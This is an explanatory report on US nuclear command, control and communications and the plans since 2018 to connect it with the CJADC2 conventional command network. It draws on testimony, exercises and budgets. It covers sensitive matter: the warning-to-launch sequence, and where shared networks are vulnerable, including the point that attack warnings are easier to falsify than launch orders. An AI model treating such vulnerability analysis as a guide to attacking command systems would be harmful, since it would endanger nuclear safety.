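# Integration of US nuclear command and control with all-domain conventional command networks

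## Nuclear and conventional command networks, and the ways they can be joined

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, links and procedures through which the US president learns of an attack and directs nuclear forces. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2, formerly JADC2) is a newer effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the US armed services, and those of allies, for conventional war. The United States is rebuilding NC3 while it builds CJADC2, and its commanders have said that the new nuclear system will work partly through the conventional one. An attack or breakdown on the conventional side may also affect nuclear command through whatever the two systems come to share.

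The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernizing them at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates US nuclear forces, has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018. Much of the detail is classified, including the rules by which the military certifies a system for nuclear use, so the public record consists largely of handbooks, testimony and interviews with former officials.

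### The five functions of NC3

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, gives NC3 five functions, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists. The chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* in the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters uses shorter names for roughly the same five.

| Function in the 2022 review | Handbook's name | What people do |
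|---|---|---|
| Detection, warning and attack characterization | Situation monitoring | Establish whether an attack is under way, from where and against what |
| Adaptive nuclear planning | Planning | Write strike plans in advance, and change them or write new ones in a crisis |
| Presidential decision-making conferencing | Decision-making | Connect the president with commanders and advisers over secure links |
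| Receipt and execution of presidential orders | Force direction | Send the order, check that it is genuine and carry it out |
| Management and direction of nuclear forces | Force management | Assign, train, deploy and maintain the forces so that they stay ready |

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, expect the five to become hard to separate in a crisis, when leaders have little time and are trying to reconcile conflicting information.

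All five must provide both positive control, which means that the forces can always use nuclear weapons when the president properly orders it, and negative control, which means that nobody can use them otherwise. These demands conflict because any lock that stops an unauthorized launch could also block an authorized one. Most US nuclear weapons contain permissive action links, electronic locks that need a code before anyone can arm the weapon, and Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow the process down.

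### One warning, from sensor to president

In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructs what would follow a missile launch from a silo in Russia, drawing on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would detect the heat of the missile's engines almost at once and pass the data to ground stations. The stations would process the data and send the result to NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace defense command in Colorado Springs; STRATCOM in Omaha; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM would then tell their commanders how confident they were that the launch was an attack.

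About ten minutes after launch, one of five large radars, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, may detect the missile in mid-flight. This provides a check on the satellite warning, since the Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. The satellite detects heat and the radar detects radio echoes, so a fault that produces a false heat reading is unlikely to produce a matching echo. Staff combine the reports with intelligence and confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. The final assessment of an attack on North America always depends partly on the judgment of NORAD's commander.

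Meanwhile, duty officers have begun an emergency conference, and they bring in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that in a massive surprise attack, the officers running the conference would probably bring in the president immediately. The Pentagon command center contacts the White House Military Office, which puts the president on the secure channel.

A missile launched from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast in about 15. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide how to respond. He might have to decide before radar had confirmed the attack.

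### One order, from president to forces

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's agreement. When strike options are discussed, the officer in charge of the Pentagon command center convenes a formal decision conference. The president can choose an option from a book carried by a military aide who always accompanies him, or ask STRATCOM to develop a new one through adaptive planning. Knight-Boyle reports that planners can prepare a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but that a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives. Lawyers review the plans even when they are prepared in a hurry.

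To give the order, the president identifies himself with a code printed on a card. The command center turns his order into an Emergency Action Message, which carries it to nuclear forces. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The center could send it within a minute of hearing from the president.

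In the missile fields, crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe, enter the plan number and turn their keys at the set time. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews' "votes" are enough to launch. This rule serves both kinds of control because one crew cannot launch alone, and a valid order can still be carried out if three crews are lost or refuse. The missiles could fire two minutes after the crews receive the order.

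A submarine receives the same message while submerged, over very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. The E-6B relay aircraft can transmit at those frequencies through a long trailing wire. (Hays also lists extremely low frequency signals, but the Navy shut down its transmitters for those in 2004, according to *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, a primer from the think tank CSIS.) The captain and executive officer open a safe to get the firing key, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives.

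Bombers can also receive orders through the E-6B, and the military is buying new very low frequency receivers and satellite terminals for them. Bombers are slower than missiles, and commanders can call them back, which leaves much more room to correct a mistake.

Airborne command posts back up the fixed ones. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can take over from the Pentagon center, and the E-6B can replace STRATCOM's operations center and launch land-based missiles itself. Cortino and Murphy write that one E-4B is always in the air, but it is safer to rely on the Department of Defense's description of an aircraft always ready to take off within minutes.

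### What CJADC2 consists of

The armed services built their older command systems separately, and analysts often had to copy data by hand from several screens. CJADC2 is meant to end that, so that a reading from a satellite, drone or ground radar can be combined with other intelligence and sent to whichever aircraft, ship or ground unit is best placed to act on it. *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026), an article from the US Army's engineering command, describes CJADC2 as a concept and a series of interconnected capabilities, not as a single program or piece of hardware. "Connecting NC3 to CJADC2" can therefore mean very different things, depending on which part of CJADC2 is involved.

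Command networks can be divided into three layers. The transport layer consists of the satellites, radios, cables and routers that carry messages, whatever their content. Above it is the data fabric, software that lets many users find, combine and analyze data held in separate systems. Mills and Rosario describe a "data integration layer" that needs common data standards, with cloud computing to store and process the data. The top layer consists of applications, the programs people use, including AI tools that sort data, pick out targets and compare an enemy's possible moves. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform for AI analysis.

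The transport layer would carry a radar track of an unknown aircraft as a string of bits. The data fabric would label the track and make it available to a ship's crew who have no connection to that radar. An application may then suggest to the crew that the aircraft is hostile. A broken router would stop the track from reaching them, but an incorrect label or suggestion would give them wrong information about the aircraft.

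### Four degrees of joining

Nuclear and conventional command can share sensors, transport, data and analysis, or planning. The public evidence for these is uneven.

Sensor sharing is well documented. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the radars that warn of a nuclear attack also serve missile defense. Successive upgrades have tied the early-warning radars more closely to missile defense. Both groups of users receive data from the same radars, though each may still analyze the data separately.

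Nuclear and conventional forces also already share the Space Force's Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which can carry both kinds of message without mixing them. The satellites are nuclear-certified, meaning that they have passed a formal process intended to keep error and ambiguity out of the nuclear command chain. Hays writes that they have been used mainly for conventional messages.

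Public sources on shared data and analysis describe plans more than existing practice. Missile-warning and missile-defense sensors currently exchange data through carefully managed links and handoffs. Hays describes a future arrangement, envisioned under CJADC2, in which AI would merge their data and decide which sensor should track which object. Warning has rested on a small number of certified systems, and he raises the publicly unresolved question of how much weight officers should give to data from many cheaper, uncertified sensors.

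The last degree of integration is shared planning staff and tools. Regional commands already join STRATCOM in nominating nuclear targets, and the Department of Defense lists the integration of planning and operations among its aims for modernizing NC3. A president may want to compare a nuclear response with a conventional one, so the people preparing both need to work from the same information. A wrong assumption in a shared planning tool could enter a nuclear plan even if the tool were not connected to a launch crew.

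Officials tend to call all of this "integration", a term that does not specify how much one system needs the other. Two systems are interoperable if they exchange data but each can work without the other, whereas one depends on the other if it cannot do its job alone. The two cases can be distinguished by asking which nuclear functions, if any, would stop if the link were cut.

The Department of Defense distinguishes two layers of NC3. A day-to-day layer supports routine command of nuclear and other government operations. Beneath it is the "thin-line", the set of survivable connections that must keep the president, the secretary of defense and senior commanders in touch through any attack. Losing a conventional network that adds detail to the day-to-day layer is an inconvenience, provided the thin-line is complete without it. But if a thin-line connection runs through a shared satellite with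 no alternative, losing the satellite could cut the president off from some of his forces. Interoperability can also gradually turn into dependence when operators retire an older path or stop practicing with it.

However, cutting the link tests only whether each system can run without the other. Two systems that pass this test can still send each other false data.

### Three routes by which trouble can cross

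CSIS distinguishes availability, the ability to use a system when needed and without interruption, from integrity, the accuracy and completeness of its data. A nuclear function needs both. Accidental faults, cyber intrusions, and physical or jamming attacks on a shared network can all affect that function, but they do different kinds of damage.

An accidental fault can disable a communications link or produce convincing but false information. A failed router or a faulty software update, perhaps one made for conventional users, could disable a link that nuclear forces also use. In 1979 a training tape produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed computer chip did the same.

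Cyber intrusion also threatens both nuclear and conventional networks. An intruder might flood or disable a network, or leave it running and alter the data it carries. Older NC3 equipment had little exposure to this because it was isolated from the internet. The Department of Defense expects new vulnerabilities as it integrates nuclear and non-nuclear command, and expects the risk to grow as systems move to internet protocols. On the conventional side, Mills and Rosario concede that the connections in CJADC2 create a "vast attack surface", and describe continuous verification of every user and device as the remedy.

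Warnings seem easier to falsify than orders. Launch crews check an Emergency Action Message against codes locked in a safe, so a forger would need much more than access to the network. Warnings have no such code. Their main protection is agreement between two different kinds of sensor, which is worth much less if an intruder has reached the software that combines the sensors' reports. Sharing analysis between nuclear and conventional networks therefore poses a greater danger to the accuracy of nuclear data than sharing a satellite that carries encrypted messages.

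Physical attack and jamming mostly threaten availability. A missile can destroy a satellite, a jammer can drown out its signal, and a nuclear explosion can burn out electronics or disturb radio over a wide area. NC3's designers have responded with parallel wired and radio paths across many frequencies, and with transmitters that hop between channels to evade jamming. None of these attacks makes data false in itself, although blinding the satellites would leave the radars without an independent check. (Imitating a signal to deceive the receiver is spoofing, which does attack the truth of the data.)

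A country at war with the United States might jam or destroy an AEHF satellite to cut off conventional units, and damage a nuclear link without intending to. Analysts call this kind of mutual exposure "entanglement." According to the Congressional Research Service, US defense officials have said they would regard an attack on NC3 assets as highly escalatory.

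## The US plan to connect the two, 2018 to 2026

The plan to join nuclear and conventional command began as an effort to replace old wiring. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Admiral Cecil Haney, who led STRATCOM from 2013 to 2016, wanted to move from "point-to-point hardwire systems" to a command network based on the Internet Protocol. He argued that this would help give the president more time and room to decide.

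A point-to-point line joins two sites and carries nothing else. An intruder has to reach that particular line, but anyone who cuts it ends the connection, so every backup needs a line of its own. On an Internet Protocol network, computers split each message into addressed packets, and routers forward the packets along whatever path is working. Many users can share the network, and it can survive the loss of individual links. However, all the paths rely on similar routers and software, so one fault or intrusion can affect many of them together. (Such a network need not touch the public internet. The military runs classified networks on the same protocol.)

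Haney named terminals, voice conferencing, air-to-ground networks and low-frequency upgrades for the E-4B command aircraft as parts of this work. He was describing better nuclear communications and did not propose in those remarks to share them with conventional forces. But the change to packets made sharing much easier, because a conventional network can also carry nuclear messages sent that way.

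### Who runs NC3

For years no single official was in charge of NC3. Congress created an oversight council for national leadership communications in the fiscal 2014 defense act, and Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* describes the arrangement before 2018 as an unwieldy set of committees. In 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made STRATCOM's commander, General John Hyten, responsible for the whole enterprise. Hyten sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff operational requirements for an entirely new NC3 system.

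STRATCOM opened its NC3 Enterprise Center in early 2019 to plan the satellites, radios and aircraft for this system, which it calls NC3 Next-Generation. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, then the center's director, said that year her staff had found ways to "align" some existing programs. The changes could affect how soon the military replaced particular systems, but she would not give examples.

STRATCOM can set requirements, but it does not buy most of the equipment. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025), Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, described the under secretary of defense for acquisition as the manager of the NC3 portfolio. The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, manages about 75 percent of the systems, according to *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense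 Activities* (2026) by Gebara, the Air Force general responsible for nuclear integration. Gebara puts the total at over 150 systems, well below the estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, perhaps because the two count systems differently.

Congress said in 2018 that it expected clearer lines of authority. In its act for fiscal 2024, it gave NC3 its own budget category and required a yearly assessment of NC3 spending. In January 2026, Hays still considered responsibility too divided. Any connection to the conventional network therefore depends heavily on the Air Force, and the first public tests took place at Air Force events.

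### Hyten and Fritzemeier describe the link

By February 2020 Hyten had become vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Breaking Defense asked him whether NC3 would shape JADC2, as the conventional effort was then called, or the other way around. Hyten answered "yes" and said NC3 would "operate in significant elements of JADC2" but would also use separate systems because nuclear work is unique. He added that the chairman had pressed the defense secretary during budget talks to get both systems right.

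To "operate in" JADC2 could mean depending on it as well as exchanging data with it. Hyten did not say which parts he meant, or whether they would carry orders to nuclear forces as well as warnings of attack. He may have meant to include warnings, since he said in the interview that data from the infrared warning satellites would no longer flow mostly apart from conventional data.

The Air Force was already designing software that could allow such mixing. One product, dataONE, would store classified and unclassified data together and show each user only what their clearance allowed. Another, crossdomainONE, would move data up and down between classification levels. Both were part of the conventional effort, and Breaking Defense did not report that either would hold nuclear data.

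Rear Admiral Ronald Fritzemeier, who succeeded Durham-Ruiz, gave a similar account that September in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Hopes Experiments Will Speed Nuclear Command Upgrades*. He called the vision for NC3 Next-Generation "completely consistent" with the ideas behind JADC2 and expected the two to be closely interrelated. He suggested that some items would belong to both. The magazine reported that officials had also considered a single command system for nuclear and conventional forces, but Fritzemeier did not say that they had chosen that option.

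He said the "old 10-year program" had to become a six-month demonstration that left a working capability behind. Many of the technologies were already mature, he said, but the military had not used them for NC3. He said STRATCOM could insert good ones "right away".

This makes integration hard for outsiders to follow. A single large program would probably have a contract, a budget line and a date on which the new network took over. If STRATCOM adds one tool at a time, each may bring a small connection to the conventional side, and officials may never announce a decision to join the two.

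### What the Air Force tested

Some of STRATCOM's trials took place within the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), the Air Force's contribution to JADC2. ABMS was a collection of networks, cloud storage and software for linking sensors to weapons. The Air Force tested it in large exercises called "onramps".

The first test, in December 2019, examined whether different services could share data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Navy, Army conduct first real world test* describes a network that relayed information to a destroyer in the Gulf of Mexico, Air Force and Navy fighters, an Army rocket unit, special forces and commanders at a base in Florida. Senior Pentagon leaders watched the data arrive on December 18. All the participants in that account are conventional forces. An officer at Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, later said people had complained that the event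 showed only shared awareness, with no command and control.

The second exercise, in early September 2020, was meant to answer that complaint. SatNews' *Advanced Battle Management System Field Test Brings Joint Force Together* (2020) describes it as a partnership between the Air Force, Northern Command and Space Command. Northern Command led planning for the scenario, in which Russia acted against US interests overseas and the United States moved forces to deter it. The confrontation escalated to cyberattacks, jamming and lasers aimed at US satellites. Finally, Russia launched six conventionally armed cruise missiles at the United States from the air and the sea.

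Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* describes the four phases of the demonstration. Participants first looked for early signs of an attack, then tracked Russian bombers and ships and tried to work out their intent. In the third phase, they had to find cruise missiles, distinguish them from other aircraft, track them and shoot them down. The last phase dealt with moving US forces around the country, including a convoy to protect Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

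Target drones simulated cruise missiles in an exercise over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The exercise used about 60 kinds of data feed, from sources including an Army radar, acoustic sensors and towers that combined radar with cameras. The data traveled over 4G and 5G links to a shared cloud, where AI software helped identify the targets. A high-speed projectile that the Army and Navy had developed for their guns shot down one drone. Will Roper, then head of Air Force acquisition, said the sequence from detection to shot took seconds.

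One Northern Command officer compared the existing method to a "12-minute-long telephone game". Separate teams watched separate screens and called one another, leaving the colonel who had to decide to combine the data mentally. During the exercise, commanders could see a common picture on a tablet that held both classified and unclassified information.

The links between the four participating test ranges kept dropping out, partly because of bad weather. Roper also judged that the AI tools for proposing courses of action needed more work. General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, was more enthusiastic and said he was no longer a skeptic. According to Roper, VanHerck and operators from four other commands would have taken the tools as they were.

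VanHerck's opinion is somewhat relevant to nuclear warning because the head of Northern Command also commands NORAD. The exercise tested tools for cruise missile defense, and nobody reported using them to assess a nuclear attack. But a commander who comes to trust such software for cruise missiles may want it for the other missiles that the same headquarters handles.

STRATCOM's part in the scenario is unclear. Defense One's *The Air Force’s ‘Connect Everything’ Project Just Had a Big Success* lists STRATCOM, Space Command and Northern Command as participants in a test of whether data on a cruise missile could be collected by sensors, stored centrally, analyzed with AI and sent to commanders. SatNews and Breaking Defense do not name STRATCOM among the partners.

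An Air Force spokesperson told Defense One that the imagined enemy attacked "aggressively and kinetically" in space, meaning it physically struck satellites as well as jamming them. The Air Force did not disclose which satellites Russia hit in the scenario, or whether anyone assessed how their loss would affect nuclear command.

A third exercise, based on a Pacific scenario, followed about two weeks later. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, the exercise used a KC-46 tanker aircraft in Hawaii to test command and control. Roper planned a fourth exercise for 2021, which would be the first to include allies.

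### The nuclear items in the experiments

The cruise missile scenario involved no nuclear orders, but ABMS exercises also tested other projects. Fritzemeier said STRATCOM was only watching for results in some cases and was helping "to insert demonstration-type capabilities" in others. He declined to name the NC3 systems involved.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, developed two of the prototypes. *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Urgently Needed to Advance Capabilities* (Freeman, MITRE, about 2021) reports that MITRE showed each in an ABMS exercise. It describes the first as a prototype for "robust message delivery", intended to improve the way leaders direct nuclear forces, and the second as a conferencing system intended to let decision-makers keep talking under attack.

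Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the country's bombers and land-based missiles, named three more items. Gebara, then the command's director of plans, says in Hankerson's *AFGSC Role in DAF Program* that the command had used the ABMS process to test them.

| Item tested | Source | NC3 function it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Robust message delivery | Freeman | Force direction |
| Resilient conferencing | Freeman | Decision-making |
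| Resilient communications for bombers | Hankerson | Force direction, though bombers also fly conventional missions |
| "Nuclear security command and control procedures" | Hankerson | Probably force management, if this means guarding weapons and bases |
| New ways to "morph data" in the missile fields | Hankerson | Unclear |

The list may include the message prototype twice. Freeman writes that MITRE's work helps give B-52 and B-2 bombers communications beyond line of sight, so the prototype may be part of what Gebara called bomber communications.

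Even so, the two MITRE prototypes concern the conference in which the president decides and the message that carries the order, both central parts of NC3. Their appearance at ABMS exercises shows that STRATCOM was interested in more than sharing sensor data, but nuclear messages did not necessarily travel over a conventional network. Each exercise included many separate trials, and the MITRE team could have run its prototypes on its own equipment.

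The details that would settle the matter are not public. Freeman does not say which exercise included each prototype, what links the messages used, how many arrived or how long they took. Neither account states whether a test reached equipment that the military had certified for nuclear use. No one has described a test in which engineers deliberately broke the conventional network to see whether nuclear messages still got through, which would be the most informative test for anyone worried about dependence on that network.

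Freeman adds that the prototypes' core ideas were entering plans for future NC3 purchases. Such planning comes well before fielding, and MITRE was describing its own work.

### From a summit to a written strategy

In June 2021 STRATCOM hosted a meeting on JADC2 data at its Nebraska headquarters. Officials from the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and NATO attended (Williams, 2021, *Second Summit Develops Joint All Domain C2 Implementation Plan*). They discussed how to carry out data projects across the military commands and how commanders' needs should inform AI policy. Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, STRATCOM's deputy commander, said that the commands "absolutely support and endorse" JADC2 as the next generation of command systems.

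STRATCOM's responsibilities also include conventional long-range strike and the military's use of the electromagnetic spectrum, so it had non-nuclear reasons to want JADC2. Williams does not mention NC3. The meeting is good evidence that STRATCOM helped shape the conventional network, but weak evidence that the command planned to move nuclear functions onto it.

The defense secretary signed the JADC2 strategy in May 2021, and the Department of Defense released a public summary in March 2022. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with JADC2. The strategy is better evidence than the earlier interviews with Hyten and Fritzemeier because it made the link official policy. Admiral Charles Richard, then STRATCOM's commander, also addressed the case for shared infrastructure in testimony in 2022.

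A line of effort is a heading under which officials organize work. The summary does not specify which NC3 functions would use JADC2, when, or with what safeguards.

### What officials disclosed in 2025 and 2026

More recently, officials have tended to discuss the two networks separately. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service told Congress only that defense officials "have discussed" integrating nuclear and conventional systems, and it identified no program to do so.

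STRATCOM's officers have discussed integration in broad terms. General Anthony Cotton, its commander until late 2025, told the Senate in March 2025 that digital engineering offered a way to bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture. Major General Brandon Parker, the command's director of global operations, said in September 2025 that designers would make NC3 able to integrate with "existing and future systems" (Vergun 2025, *War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization*). That phrase could include CJADC2, but it could also refer to making a new radio work in an old bomber.

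Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, had promised senators that he would keep revising war plans while "integrating nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities in all domains". He also told them that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together on requirements for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, including requirements for the system that combines warning data and assesses attacks. This work is one of the more concrete recent signs that nuclear warning is becoming part of a larger network, but a search for "CJADC2" alone would miss it because it belongs to a missile defense program.

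*FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), by the head of Global Strike Command, gives the fullest public list of current work. The command has finished updating the emergency communications equipment in its missile launch centers and is planning a replacement that will connect to future satellites. It is fielding new very low frequency receivers, and new long-range communications for the B-52.

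Two other items on Davis's list are more relevant to integration. The Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System will combine older mission-planning programs into one tool that people can use together in real time. Davis does not say whether it will also plan conventional missions. If it does, nuclear and conventional planners could share software even though their communications remain separate. The command is also developing a digital network that does not depend on satellites. The network continues Haney's move away from old wiring, but its stated purpose is to strengthen nuclear communications against advanced threats, with no mention of sharing them.

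Davis did not mention CJADC2 in his testimony. Neither did Gebara two days later, although he had praised the nuclear tests in ABMS about five years earlier. Their silence proves little, because both generals were defending the budget for nuclear forces before subcommittees that oversee those forces, and they could not discuss classified connections in public. But they described many NC3 projects and did not cite a link to CJADC2 as a reason to fund any of them.

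The plans for command aircraft have also moved away from consolidation. In 2020 the Pentagon wanted one new type of aircraft to replace both the E-4B and the E-6B. It is now buying the E-4C to replace the E-4B, and the E-130J to relay orders to submarines. In November 2025 it told the Air Force to find a replacement for the E-6B in its role as STRATCOM's airborne command post. Although officials speak of integration, NC3 may end up with more kinds of dedicated aircraft than it has today.

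STRATCOM is looking for new technology outside the government. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that the NC3 Enterprise Center has invited companies, universities and other research bodies into an "NC3 Innovation Alliance". Members will work under a cooperative research agreement, which lets federal and private laboratories share research. Fritzemeier said in 2020 that the center wanted to reach Silicon Valley companies, as the Air Force and Navy were doing. If the alliance attracts the firms that supply CJADC2, the two networks could end up using similar software without any formal decision to connect them.

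The published budget figures list the two efforts separately. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for the E-4C, $1.2 billion for the submarine relay mission and $1.3 billion for the satellites that will replace AEHF, according to the Congressional Research Service. For fiscal 2027, the department wants more than $2 billion to move beyond "fragmented" CJADC2 deployments and bring command software together on one screen, DefenseScoop reports. None of this money is labeled for connecting NC3 to CJADC2, but any of these requests, or the classified budget, could include such work.

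CJADC2 has been changing, which makes it hard to connect to. The Government Accountability Office reported in April 2025 that further progress depended on a comprehensive framework. The Air Force's contribution is now the DAF Battle Network, which joins about 50 programs, according to Blumenstein in *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*. Experiments also continue. The Watch (2026) describes one at Nellis in November 2025 that focused on AI, teamwork between people and machines, and automating the steps from detection to attack. It lists other US services, Canada and the United Kingdom as participants, but no nuclear command.

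Hays concludes that CJADC2 focuses on conventional operations and that the Air Force has not formally incorporated its battle management system into nuclear operations. The earlier tests are compatible with this, since MITRE could show a nuclear message prototype at an ABMS exercise without anyone approving ABMS for real nuclear orders. Such approval would presumably require certification, and because the certification rules are secret, an outsider cannot tell how far any application has gone. The public record shows only that officials adopted integration as a goal, tested some pieces of it in about 2020 and 2021, and have not announced that any nuclear function now depends on CJADC2.

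Bombers may bring the networks together sooner. The B-52 and B-2 already fly both nuclear and conventional missions, and the new B-21 will too. Davis describes the B-21 as a "networked sensor-shooter" that will share information with other forces and accept new software quickly. It will also need a secure way to receive nuclear orders, so its designers will have to decide how much equipment the two kinds of communication share on board, whatever officials decide about the larger networks.

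## The argument for shared infrastructure, and what an extra path is worth

Admiral Richard, then head of STRATCOM, defended the overlap between nuclear and conventional command at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on March 8, 2022. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had asked how the Department of Defense should choose among competing communications needs under JADC2. According to STRATCOM's transcript, Richard replied that he was "very pleased" that a subset of the JADC2 work was for nuclear command. He said the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent" so that the military could integrate them.

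Senator Mike Rounds then asked about the separation that he thought the military "always" tried to keep between the two. Richard rejected the premise. "We never have and we will never be able to achieve that," he said, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. (STRATCOM's version drops a "not" just before this and has him say that separation is possible.)

Richard said that nuclear-capable aircraft have to operate among other aircraft, and someone must be able to tell a pilot where the others are. He said conventional command systems could make the nuclear system more redundant and resilient "where appropriate", and that the country could not afford two completely separate systems. But part of nuclear command, he said, must always meet a higher standard because it has to withstand the worst threats planners can postulate. Regular command and control does not have to,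 "and that is why we separate it out".

Richard was therefore defending partial separation, though he did not say in public which functions belong on the protected side. He argued that sharing infrastructure saves money through reuse, gets new technology to nuclear forces sooner, lets commanders see conventional and nuclear operations together, and gives messages more routes. Each of these benefits requires a different amount of sharing, and some of them conflict.

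### What reuse might save

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) divides the $154 billion estimate for NC3 into $78 billion for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. Modernization accounts for $79 billion, and the rest pays for operating and sustaining the systems. The estimate is $37 billion higher than the one from 2023. Some of the increase comes from the later ten-year window, but $29 billion of it falls in the eight years that both estimates cover. The main causes are replacements for the command aircraft and the AEHF satellites, and new missile-warning satellites in lower orbits.

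C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022) cites an earlier estimate of $77 billion for 2019 through 2028, and the Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* (2021) cites one of $94 billion. Both describe the money as modernization or replacement costs, but the figures probably include operations too, since the latest estimate for modernization alone is below $94 billion. If so, the ten-year cost has doubled since 2019, which helps explain why reuse appeals to officials.

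Neither Richard nor the Congressional Budget Office estimated how much integration would save. Even the cost of the conventional side is unclear, because JADC2 spending is spread across many programs and agencies, as C4ISRNET noted. An estimate would have to start with the cost of the dedicated nuclear equipment that sharing would make unnecessary, then subtract the cost of bringing the shared equipment up to nuclear standards and keeping it there.

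That second cost can be large. Aerial tankers, for example, refuel bombers on nuclear missions as well as conventional aircraft. At the 2022 hearing, Senator Tim Kaine said he understood that the tankers vary in protection against electromagnetic pulse, the burst from a nuclear explosion that damages electronics. Richard replied that he was "one of the customers" of the fleet and had to state his requirements clearly. He also hoped to need fewer tankers because new engines would let the B-52 burn less fuel. Sharing tankers is surely cheaper than buying a separate nuclear fleet, but the Air Force must either harden aircraft that will mostly fly conventional missions or leave STRATCOM relying on less protected ones.

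Budget tables can also make sharing look like a saving when it only divides the cost between missions. The Congressional Budget Office assigns half the cost of the new low-orbit warning satellites to nuclear forces, because the satellites also help missile defense. It assigns a quarter of the cost of the B-52 and B-21 bombers to the nuclear mission, a share based on discussions with operational staff and on how the Air Force organizes its forces. Counting the full cost of those aircraft would raise the ten-year total for nuclear bombers from $65 billion to $149 billion without changing what taxpayers pay.

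Some nuclear equipment probably has no conventional substitute. The program to replace the Minuteman III missile includes new fiber-optic cable between 450 silos and 45 launch control centers. The budget office counts the cable as a missile cost and excludes it from the $154 billion. A conventional network might carry a message to the edge of a missile field, but the Air Force would still need its own connection to each silo.

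Richard compared sharing with having two completely separate systems, the most expensive alternative. In practice, officials decide item by item whether to share a satellite, a radio or a planning program. Sharing could save a great deal on some items and cost more than a dedicated system on others.

### Getting new technology sooner

Richard told Gillibrand that the military should take "full advantage" of its investments in conventional command. The age of the nuclear equipment makes this attractive. He told another senator that the designers of the Minuteman III had planned for ten years of service and made no provision for modernizing it. Air Force engineers had to reverse-engineer the missile to update it. He expected its replacement to bring a much better command system for the land-based force.

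Some design work already covers both networks. Slides from 2022 published by NDIA, a defense industry association, describe a "Comprehensive C2 Study" for JADC2 and for national command, including nuclear command. STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center, George Mason University and the Georgia Tech Research Institute contributed to the study, which was to produce operational concepts, use cases and models. Engineers can reuse such work on both networks without connecting them.

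The same is true of equipment. A nuclear program can buy a router or copy software developed for conventional forces and run it on an isolated network. This gives STRATCOM much of the benefit of the conventional investment, although testing the product for nuclear use may take up some of the time saved.

But if both networks run the same product, they also have the same hidden flaws. An attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used router may be able to exploit it on both networks if he can reach both. A faulty update could disable both on the same day even if they aren't connected. If STRATCOM counts the conventional network as a backup, it has a reason to want different equipment there, even though buying the same equipment would be quicker.

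### Bombers and the common picture

Commanders need to see conventional and nuclear operations together because the same bombers carry out both. According to the Congressional Research Service, one headquarters, STRATCOM's air component in Louisiana, is responsible for both kinds of strike. Its commander also leads Air Force Global Strike Command.

Richard said he could use a bomber "strategically" through one command path, use it conventionally through another, or hand it to a regional commander. He wanted the same flexibility for hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can maneuver in flight, and asked that the department not label them strategic, theater or tactical.

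Suppose the United States is at war with a nuclear-armed country and a regional commander asks for six B-52s to launch conventional cruise missiles. While the bombers are away, STRATCOM has six fewer aircraft it could load with nuclear weapons. Its planners need to know where each bomber is, what it is carrying, how soon it could return and which tankers it would need. If the conventional and nuclear staffs keep separate records, both may count on the same aircraft. If STRATCOM later sends a nuclear-armed bomber through the same region, friendly fighter pilots and air defense crews must know not to shoot at it.

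The same staff may have to watch several countries at once. Richard said he worried about "opportunistic aggression", in which one rival takes advantage of a crisis involving another, and about two rivals acting together. STRATCOM's officers therefore had to work out how events in one place might change an opponent's decisions elsewhere. Richard also told senators that nuclear deterrence was part of "integrated deterrence", the Biden administration's term for using every available instrument to deter an opponent.

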